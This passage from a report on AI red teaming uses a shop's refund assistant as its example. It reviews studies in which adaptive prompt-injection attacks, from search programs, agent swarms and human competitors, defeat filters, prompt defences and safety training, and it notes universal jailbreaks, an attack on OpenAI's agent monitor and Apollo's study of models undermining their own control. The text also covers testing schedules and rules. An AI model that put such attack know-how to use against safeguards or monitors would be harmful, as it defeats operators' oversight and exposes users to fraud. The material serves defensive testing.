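For defences that protect agents, the researchers mainly used a search program in which one language model proposed new attacks and another scored them, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. For the remaining defences, the researchers mostly trained an attacker model by trial and error, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each example. The table shows how well the search program did against agents that used two different models.

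| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI, a filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
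| PromptGuard, a filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor, a filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON, which runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on Gemini, but the search program got through 71 per cent of the time. The filter also roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested any of these defences on that model with only the fixed attack could have credited the defence with protection the model already had.

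Training was no more effective as the only defence. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, reported that 2 per cent of fixed attacks succeeded against it. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time against an attacker model.

People did even better than the search program. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the program. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

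The defences may still be useful despite these results. The researchers wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break them, not how much effort that would take. They also gave the search program the filters' confidence scores, which a fraudster would not normally see. With PIGuard in place, the median successful search against Gemini needed 46 attempts instead of 13, so the filter could be worth using if the shop's staff would notice a few dozen strange emails.

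The study left out designs in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks would certainly fail against them. Such designs suit fewer tasks. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on filters, instructions or training alone, but little evidence about the effect of restricting what an agent can do.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested ten defences on five models using an attacker with less information, a program that could see only whether each attack succeeded. On an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard again blocked every fixed attack, but 28 per cent of adaptive ones succeeded. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that agent, but only one of them, Progent, also held up against adaptive attacks.

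Progent limits an agent's tool calls to those a policy allows. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says Progent's developers report attack success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent in their own adaptive tests. The paper identifies the language model that writes the policy as the part to attack, since the rest of Progent follows fixed rules. The shop could avoid this weakness by having a person write the refund rules.

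Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, without naming an action. The refund assistant handles every email in much the same way, because it decides what to do from what a stranger has written. This is another reason to put the main fix in the refund tool.

The newest study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), warns against treating the failure of old attacks as a sign of safety. It reports that attacks from a human red-teaming competition now work less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But teams of AI agents that shared notes and built on each other's best attempts succeeded against all the models tested, including four versions of Gemini. The agents did better when they used more capable models.

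In that study, attackers tried to trigger harmless but unrelated actions, such as recording a health measurement while the agent was booking a tutor. A model might resist more often if the action were plainly harmful, but a refund of 199 dollars looks as routine as recording a health measurement, so the shop can't rely on its assistant to notice anything wrong. The researchers had also switched off the defences that Google places around Gemini.

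### Keeping old attacks useful

For each confirmed finding, the testers should add the simplest attack that still works and a few variants to the regression suite. They should also record how often the attack succeeded before the fix. It helps to include harmless emails that resemble the attack, such as one from a customer who really did speak to head office. If the filter starts blocking these, the testers will find out before customers complain.

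A test suite becomes less informative once developers use it to build the fix. If they adjust the filter until the attacks in all 50 stored emails fail, rerunning those emails can only show whether the filter still recognises them, not how the assistant would handle an email from outside the suite. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that defences reported to stop almost every attack in public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

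In 2024, Microsoft described a "break-fix" cycle for Phi-3, its family of small language models. The team trained the model, measured it on benchmarks, had red teamers attack it and used the weaknesses they found to prepare the next round of training data. Over several rounds, the models improved on a range of safety benchmarks. Repeating the cycle can reveal weaknesses that the last round of training missed, but only if red teamers look for new attacks each time.

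In *Rapid Response*, a 2024 study, Peng and colleagues took one example of each type of jailbreak, had a model generate many similar ones and trained an input filter on them. The filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It also helped against a set that differed from the examples, but much less, cutting the success rate by a factor of more than 15.

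The shop can withhold part of its suite from the developers. If it has 20 attack templates, the testers might share 14 and keep 6 for retests. They should divide the suite by template, so that near-copies of one email don't end up in both parts. Google took a similar precaution when it trained Gemini on one set of tools and tested it on others. However, it used the same attack programs for both, so the tests could not show how the model would handle a new kind of attack.

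A hidden template also loses its value once the testers explain in detail why it worked and the developers fix the weakness it exploited. The testers should then move the template to the shared part and write a replacement.

### When only the supplier can fix it

The shop can rewrite its refund tool, but it can't retrain a rented model or change the supplier's filters. If the model treats text in an email as an instruction, only the supplier can change that behaviour in the model itself. The shop can send the supplier the attack, the model version and the measured success rate, and ask which version will include a fix, but it has little control over whether or when the supplier releases one.

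In the meantime, the shop can add its own filter, restrict the refund tool or switch to another model. Switching may remove one weakness but introduce others. Kurakin and colleagues found that several models that anyone can download and run, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, had remarkably little resistance to prompt injection despite doing well on general tests. The shop could do the training itself with such a model, but few online shops have staff who could do it well.

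A supplier's fix also comes as part of a new model, and the shop's own fixes may not work on it. When the untrusted text was paraphrased, Actor Critic attacks almost never succeeded on Gemini 1.5, but 53 per cent succeeded on Gemini 2.0, even without adapting to the defence. These tests used different tasks, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. Shi and colleagues nevertheless advise retesting defences on each new version. If the supplier trained the new model on the attack the shop reported, the shop also needs to test new variants of it, because repeating the original would show little more than that the training covered that attack.

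### How many findings get fixed

There seems to be no independent count of how many AI red-team findings organisations fix. The available figures come from surveys by companies that sell security testing. Their customers have already chosen to pay for tests, so they may fix more than other organisations. The testing companies also benefit if the numbers make the problem look serious. Ofcom's interviews suggest that some firms skip repairs to launch sooner, but the interviews do not show how common this is.

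An organisation can measure its own fix rate once it decides what counts as fixed. Suppose that by November the shop's new refund tool has passed an adaptive retest, the filter for order notes has passed only a replay, and the developers are still working on the leak of street addresses. The shop could report that it has fixed two of three findings or only one, depending on whether it accepts a replay as enough. For a severe finding, it should require an adaptive retest and a check that ordinary requests still work. It should list accepted risks separately, because otherwise a manager could improve the fix rate by accepting every risk that is difficult to fix. It should also report each level of severity separately, so that a fix for silly rhymes doesn't count as much as a fix for leaked addresses.

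## Who does the testing

A manager who both decides which risks to accept and reports how many findings the developers have fixed has a lot of control over how safe the system looks. An organisation therefore needs to divide the work so that nobody is the only judge of their own system. It can also bring in outside testers, who may be more willing to report bad news but depend on the organisation for access.

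### Roles in a test cycle

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides the work among experts in the system's field, the manager responsible for the system, a risk manager, an executive and an attack planner, who also carries out the attacks. If the test could affect other systems, people who know how those systems connect to the target should join too.

| Role | Planning | Execution | Evaluation | Remediation |
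|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planner | Writes the plan and scenarios | Attacks the system and keeps records | Analyses the results and writes the red-team report | None |
| Domain expert | Helps judge which harms are realistic | None | Advises on the final report | None |
| System manager | Finds money and staff, supplies information about the system | Provides the test environment | Checks the red-team report for errors, writes the final report | Draws up the improvement plan and carries it out |
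| Risk manager | Estimates the harm to the whole business | None | Advises on the final report | Judges whether the plan reduces the risk enough |
| Executive | Approves the exercise | None | Receives the final report where necessary | Approves the plan and follows its progress |

In the shop, a member of the security staff could plan the attacks, and the head of customer service could be the system manager. The domain expert might be a clerk who has handled refunds for years and knows the stories dishonest customers tell. For a medical system, the Japanese guide suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law. A small shop may have to give several of these roles to one person, but the planner and the system manager should always be different people.

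The guide requires the planner to be independent of the system manager, but the manager provides the planner's budget. A head of customer service in a hurry to launch could therefore fund only a short test. The shop can prevent this by paying for tests from the security budget. It can also send the red team's own report to the owner, in case the final report plays down a finding.

### Temporary and standing teams

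Under the Japanese guide, the red team dissolves before the repairs are finished, so the planner has no duties in remediation. The organisation keeps the team's report, the improvement plan and, for a set period, the logs. These records show which attacks worked, but they are less likely to show why the testers gave up on an attack that nearly worked or which colleague explained how order notes get into the database.

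A temporary team costs nothing between exercises, and the organisation can choose people with the skills the next test needs. Its members also have no earlier conclusions about the system to defend.

A standing team remembers which attacks nearly worked, keeps its tools working and can retest a fix on the day it is ready. Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations by late 2024 and could try on one product what had worked on another. But people who attack the same system for years develop habits. If they have always started with emails, they may never think to try the order notes. They may also be reluctant to discover that a filter they approved earlier never worked. Much of their knowledge is lost when they leave, so a standing team needs written records almost as much as a temporary one does.

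The shop could change some of the attackers each cycle while one permanent employee looks after the findings, the regression suite and the list of untested threats. If it prefers a temporary team, it should at least keep the team together until the retest. This would be a small change to the Japanese guide: the team would disband at the end of step 15 instead of at step 14.

### What independence means

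An organisation that only wants to find and fix weaknesses in its system has less need for independent testers. If a tester gets the system to issue a fraudulent refund, that proves the weakness exists, no matter who pays the tester. Independence matters more when other people have to trust a test that found no weaknesses, because they can't see how hard the testers tried.

Testers' independence depends on who pays them, who chooses the scope of the test and who may publish the results. The scope has to include access, since permission to study a tool, such as one that issues refunds, is of little use to a tester who can't see its logs. An internal red team can be independent of the system's manager, but its employer still controls its pay, the scope of its tests and the publication of its results.

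A hired firm is paid by the client whose systems it tests, and the contract usually sets the scope and who may see the report. The firm may go easy on a client in the hope of another contract, or exaggerate its findings to sell more tests. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about such a conflict in *AI Security Priorities*. Three of them work for Irregular, the firm that built the environment for Anthropic's cyber exercises, and two of the three own part of the firm. Their paper recommends standards for top-level red teaming, which experts at a workshop ranked second for cost-effectiveness among possible priorities. Irregular sells red teaming and helped design the paper's interviews and workshop.

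The research organisation RAND, where some of the other contributors work, therefore gave independent reviewers the full disclosure before they read the paper. It asked them whether the method could have favoured Irregular and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. As a cheaper version of this check, the shop could ask a second firm to review the first firm's plan and findings, without offering the second firm the repair work.

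A company that runs a bug bounty pays the rewards and sets the boundaries, but participants choose where to look within them, so they have more say over the scope than most hired firms. The bounty's rules determine whether participants may publish their findings. Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard forms for reporting flaws and safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith. They also recommend sending reports to every company affected, since a weakness in the shop's rented model may exist in other customers' systems too.

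The shop could make a bounty part of its testing programme by giving the public access to a staging copy with invented customers. Its own testers would then evaluate each report as they do their own results. The reward has to compete with what fraud would earn. A working attack can earn up to 200 dollars each time it is used, so a reward of 100 dollars would appeal mainly to people who would never have stolen anything. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions bounties as a way to learn of attacks already spreading online.

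The government funds that institute, so no company can punish it by withholding a fee. It publishes results, but it tests safeguards in partnership with AI companies and needs their cooperation for much of this work. Its best-known comparison of two systems doesn't name either one, so a customer can't use it to choose a supplier.

An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organisation but works inside a company, with access that outsiders normally lack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such arrangement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI except the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. However, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides what they can see and can request redactions to what Transluce publishes.

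### Attackers and defenders together

Security specialists call the defenders the blue team, and call it purple teaming when attackers and defenders work together. Majumdar and colleagues want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team until the system is retired. In the shop, a tester could send an injected email while the developer of the filter watches the logs. If the email gets through, the developer can see which rule missed it, change the rule and ask for another attempt a few minutes later. In the September cycle, by contrast, the developers had to wait until the five days of attacks and the analysis were finished.

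The UK institute has worked in a similar way with the companies whose safeguards it attacks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the institute describes work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on the classifiers that monitor conversations with its models. In both cases the two sides found attacks, reported them and worked on the fixes together. Companies repair their defences sooner this way than when a report arrives months after the tests.

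One objection is that a joint exercise can't show whether the staff would notice a real attack, because they are expecting one. Another is that people who work closely together may start to share the same assumptions. For example, the attacker might hear so much about how the filter works that they focus on attacking it, and nobody tries the refund tool directly.

Closeness can also affect what testers are willing to publish. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its reliance on good working relationships with AI companies influenced its decision to let participants leave its pilot assessment silently and made it less inclined to dispute redactions. In some cases it also refrained from making an unflattering claim. METR did not ask the companies to approve the report, but it sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes after their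 comments.

Even testers who are unpaid and formally free to publish can face this pressure, because they may still want the company to invite them back. Anyone judging a tester's independence should also ask who decides whether the work continues. METR deserves some credit for disclosing the pressure, since few testers have an interest in doing so.

An organisation can get most of the benefit of joint work if different people do the retest. The shop's tester and developer could spend a week improving the filter together. Someone who had not worked on it would then try to get a refund with the new filter in place, by any route the plan allows, and report to the owner.

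### The UK institute's repeated tests

The AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of a series of leading AI systems by looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. It has found one for every system tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

The institute measures a safeguard's strength by how long an expert takes to find such an attack. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the later one, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

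This is better evidence of progress than a falling success rate on stored attacks, because the expert could adapt to each system. The institute attributes the progress to extra layers of defence at several companies, including new safety training, live monitoring and faster fixes for the jailbreaks testers find. It also expects a novice would need far longer than an expert.

The number 40 is very uncertain, since the institute gives only one time for each system. If an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of the search, and the two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the later one takes at least r times as long as the earlier one is 1/(1 + r). For seven hours against ten minutes, r is 42 and the chance is about 2 per cent, so the later system probably was harder to break. But under the same assumption about the search, the 95 per cent confidence interval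 for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to more than 1,600. The assumption is crude, particularly for an attack that the expert could look up, but one search per system can't establish how much harder the later one was.

The two systems may also come from different companies. If they do, the comparison does not show one company's product improving. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, and the institute often found jailbreaks for other malicious requests much more easily. Even among recent releases, basic, widely available attacks worked on some systems, while others took experts many hours to break. Models that anyone can download remained especially easy to attack, because users can remove the safeguards.

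More capable models were not reliably safer either. The institute used data from the Gray Swan competition to compare models' scores on a test of difficult scientific questions with their resistance to attack. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The shop therefore can't assume that a more intelligent replacement model will be harder to deceive. It also can't infer much from how long it takes to jailbreak a model on biology questions, because a fraudulent refund request looks far more ordinary than those questions do.

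The AI Security Institute helps companies strengthen their safeguards, so it has an interest in showing that safeguards improve. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes "huge strides" but also states that every system remained vulnerable. The finding that experts could break every system is easier to trust, because it makes neither the companies nor the institute look good. In May 2026, the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

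### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in an essay, and the company pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these include time to fix problems before findings are published.

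Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and the two already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore does not meet the standard a group of evaluators had argued for in an open letter, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

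Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives the evaluators much more freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes it as the highest of three planned levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge publicly. At the highest level, METR has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

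On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. The terms of these agreements differ considerably from those of METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

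| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
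| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Only staff whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest others | Only researchers whom OpenAI approves |
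| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions | Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

The details of staff contact come from two UA.News articles, *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because it is unfavourable. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full report. Transluce will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

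METR's work at OpenAI covers alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest training run in which models are rewarded for good results. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI describes this scope as narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its discoveries. Goodfire's role is therefore closer to joint development than to an independent check.

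OpenAI has not yet delivered the employee-level access that Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group and objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage an employee who knows about a problem that management has missed. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it falls short of the pledge.

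Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, but only with one evaluator, which it chose itself. Since the announcement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The reviews assess a case that Anthropic had already written, which is a narrower task than working inside the company and deciding what to investigate.

Deeper access to OpenAI has already led to findings. In a separate project that METR published on 22 October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

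Access also gives testers more material than a small team can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the supervision of large banks, but Krell points out that banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. The three researchers had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

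## Periodic, change-triggered and continuous testing

An organisation can test an AI system on fixed dates, test it when something has changed, or run attacks against it all the time. Most programmes will need a mixture, which is hard to plan or to compare with another company's if people call any frequent testing "continuous".

### What starts a test

In periodic testing, each test cycle starts on a scheduled date, as with the shop's exercises in March and September. Each exercise goes through all four stages, and the developers get the findings once the testers have analysed the logs. If a weakness appears in April, testers might not look for it until September.

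In change-triggered testing, a defined event, such as a new model version, a new tool or an incident, starts the cycle. The organisation has to list these events in advance and have a way to detect them. The cycle still has four stages, but testers can limit it to whatever the change may have affected. When the organisation makes the change itself, it can delay the change until the developers have fixed the problems the testers found.

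In continuous testing, attacks run all the time or on every change, and the developers who make repairs get the results without waiting for a scheduled exercise. Programs run most of the attacks and sort the results, while people confirm the findings and occasionally revise the plan. Developers need to review the results frequently, because if they look only once a quarter, they will make repairs only once a quarter, even if the attacks run constantly.

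Running attacks on every change differs from change-triggered testing because nobody decides whether a particular change deserves a test, and nobody writes a new plan or report for it. An hour after editing one sentence of the system prompt, a developer at the shop would get the results of an automatic attack run, along with any other software errors.

| | Periodic | Change-triggered | Continuous |
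|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the attacks | A date | An event on a written list | Every change, or nothing in particular because they never stop |
| How much of the cycle it covers | All four stages | All four stages, often only for the parts that changed | Attacks and grading, with a permanent route to repair and retest |
| When results reach a fix | After the exercise | After the exercise, if possible before the change goes live | As soon as someone confirms a finding |

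### Cases that are hard to classify

The shop can fairly call its nightly replay of 50 stored emails continuous testing of known attacks if any success alerts a developer who has to deal with it the next morning. The program runs on a schedule, like periodic testing, but the developer handles its results without waiting for an exercise. If nobody has to read the results, the shop is only collecting logs. The label should include "of known attacks" because the program could run for years without trying anything new.

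Live monitoring also runs continuously, but it isn't testing, because nobody is attacking the system on the owner's behalf. It can give the shop a reason to test, for example if refunds to new customers double in a week.

An open bug bounty lets outsiders attack the system on any day, and a good report could reach a developer within hours. However, the organisation running it can't make anyone attack in a particular week. A bounty can therefore supplement continuous testing but can't replace it, unless the organisation also pays a few regular participants to work a minimum number of hours each month.

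A yearly exercise is periodic even if its automated attacker makes 10,000 attempts and learns from each one, because "continuous" describes when the attacks run and "adaptive" describes how the attacker chooses its next attempt. A vendor could truthfully sell a continuous service that replays the same list of attacks every day, so a buyer should ask both when the attacks run and how they are chosen.

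The most awkward case is when a supplier updates its model without telling anyone. A new model is on the shop's list of events that should trigger a test, but no test starts because the shop doesn't know the model has changed. The shop can ask for advance notice in its contract, or rent a dated version that the supplier promises not to alter. It can also check the version name in its logs, although a supplier may change a model and keep the name.

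The nightly program can also detect a change. Suppose each of the 50 emails still works 1 per cent of the time and the program sends each one once a night. Even if nothing changes, at least one email will succeed on about 40 per cent of nights, and developers who got an alert each time would soon ignore them. If an alert requires three successes in one night, an unchanged assistant will set it off about five times a year. If an update raises the success rate to 10 per cent, the chance of an alert on the first night is 89 per cent.

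These figures assume that attempts are independent, and replaying old emails can't reveal a new kind of weakness. This is a good reason to schedule a few exercises on fixed dates, since they take place whether or not anyone has noticed a change.

### Which changes should start a test

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends periodic red teaming after release "as necessary" but doesn't suggest an interval. It does list events that would prompt it, including changes in the outside world, new or altered safeguards, further training and changes to the system prompt.

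The outside world can change in two ways. In data drift, the system's inputs change. For example, if the shop begins selling in Brazil, customers will write in Portuguese, which its email filter may handle badly. In concept drift, the right response to the same input changes. If a new law gives customers 30 days to return goods instead of 14, the system should now grant some refunds that it was previously right to refuse. The testers then have to correct the grader and the test orders before attacking, or they will count legitimate refunds as successful attacks.

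Adding a safeguard is a reason to test again, because a new filter may let through an attack that the old one blocked.

The Japanese list should also include new tools and wider permissions. Suppose the shop accepts an expected loss of 3 dollars per attack attempt. With a refund limit of 200 dollars, it can tolerate an attack success rate of 1.5 per cent, and 199 failed attacks in a row are enough to rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. If the shop raises the limit to 500 dollars, it can tolerate only 0.6 per cent, which takes 498 failed attacks in a row to confirm. The earlier test is then too small, even though the model hasn't changed.

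| Event | How the shop could notice it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New or further-trained model | Supplier's notice, version name in the logs or a nightly alert | The whole regression suite, then adaptive attacks for every severe risk |
| Edited system prompt | Change history of the prompt | The regression suite, with repeats |
| New or altered safeguard | Release log | Old attacks, new attacks on the safeguard and ordinary customer emails |
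| New tool | Developer's request to connect it | New risk scenarios for whatever the tool can do |
| Wider permissions | Manager's request to change the setting | Old attacks, with enough attempts for the new limit |
| Data drift | Monthly comparison of incoming emails | Attacks in the new language or format |
| Concept drift | Change in the law or the market | The grader and test orders, then attacks that exploit the new rule |
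| Incident or newly published attack | Security news, complaints or a supplier's warning | The attack itself and several variants |

The size of the test should depend on the change. If the shop edits its system prompt every week, it can't spend five days attacking the assistant each time. An automatic run of the regression suite is reasonable after a one-sentence edit, but a new model needs human testers and adaptive attacks.

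Small changes can add up, though. After 20 minor edits, the system prompt may have little in common with the one tested in the last full exercise, even if no single edit justified a new one. The shop should therefore compare the current assistant with the version from that exercise, not with last week's. Someone other than the person who wants the change should decide how much testing it needs.

### How the EU Code combines dates and events

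*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when companies should test the most advanced models on the European market. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the testing rules.

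That chapter doesn't apply to the shop. Its drafters say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They were also concerned with bigger dangers than refund fraud, such as help with biological weapons, large cyber-attacks and people losing control of a model. Red teaming is one of several methods the companies can use to assess these risks. A smaller organisation could still arrange its tests the way the chapter does.

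Throughout a model's life, the company runs lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points. It chooses these points and has to justify them in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risk. A trigger point can be a certain amount of training, a stage of development, a wider group of users, a new tool or a length of time. The Code describes companies as doing this "continuously", but by the definitions used here the testing is periodic or change-triggered.

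The company also monitors the model after release. Samwald and colleagues list bug bounties, user feedback and incident reports as forms of monitoring. If any of this information is worrying, the company has to test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the standard for the tests, which the lighter evaluations don't have to meet. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also test the safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks. Under the appendix, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must test the model too, unless it is about as safe as one the company has already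 assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

The company must complete a full assessment before releasing the model. Measure 7.6 then requires another whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. For example, the model may have gained new tools or more computing power for each answer, people may be using it in new ways, or a similar model may have come close to causing a serious incident. New research suggesting that the old tests were misleading can also be a reason.

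If the company plans to release a changed model, it must finish the new assessment first. If an event it didn't plan triggers the assessment, it has "a reasonable amount of time" rather than a fixed number of days. But the Code does set fixed deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. A company has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

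Measure 7.6 also requires the company to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with the results of a full assessment. The company can reuse earlier work that still applies. It can skip the report for a model if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed since the last report, if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

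The exception for unchanged models is a weak point for security, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same. If someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards, the company may still have to reassess the model because its safety argument no longer holds. But that depends on the company noticing the jailbreak, whereas a fixed date would prompt a reassessment even if the company missed it.

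The Code also requires the company to review its safety framework at least once every 12 months after releasing a model. The company checks whether the procedures are still suitable and whether staff have followed them. It could do this without testing the model, so the 12-month interval is not a requirement for yearly testing.

Suppose a company releases a leading model in January. In April it wants to let the model control a web browser, so it does another full assessment before launching the feature and submits an updated report. The next report is due by October unless an exception applies, and the framework review is due the following January. The company runs the lighter evaluations at whatever points it has chosen.

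### Yearly duties in Illinois and the companies' own choices

Illinois sets more dates than the EU Code, but most are for paperwork. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

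From 2028, these large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster points out that similar laws in California and New York don't require a yearly audit. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law and how well its internal controls work, but doesn't have to attack the model. A company could therefore pass its audit in a year when nobody looked for new jailbreaks, if its framework allowed this.

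The law deals with testing mainly when a company releases a model. A large developer has to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks and their results by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must also send a state agency a summary of any assessments of risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The law doesn't state how often the company has to make the assessments themselves.

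| Rule | When it applies | What the company has to do | Does it require a test of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | At trigger points the company chooses | Lighter evaluation | Yes |
| EU Code | Before release, and when the safety argument may no longer hold | Full assessment | Yes, except where earlier results still apply |
| EU Code | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Updated report with a full assessment | Yes, except where earlier results still apply |
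| EU Code | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | Review of the safety framework | No |
| Illinois | Each new or substantially modified model | Published summary of risk assessments | Only as far as the company's framework does |
| Illinois | Every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | Summary of assessments of internal use | No |
| Illinois | Every year | Review of the framework and an independent audit | No |

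Both sets of rules leave important choices to the companies. A signatory of the EU Code chooses its own trigger points, and a developer in Illinois must explain in its framework when it considers a model "substantially modified". Two companies could follow the same rules and test their models at very different rates.

A customer comparing suppliers should therefore look in their frameworks for the events that trigger a test, who decides whether a change is big enough to require one, and the longest time allowed between full assessments. Illinois will require large developers to publish their frameworks, though they can remove sensitive details. The EU Code requires them to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the triggers may not be public.

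### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

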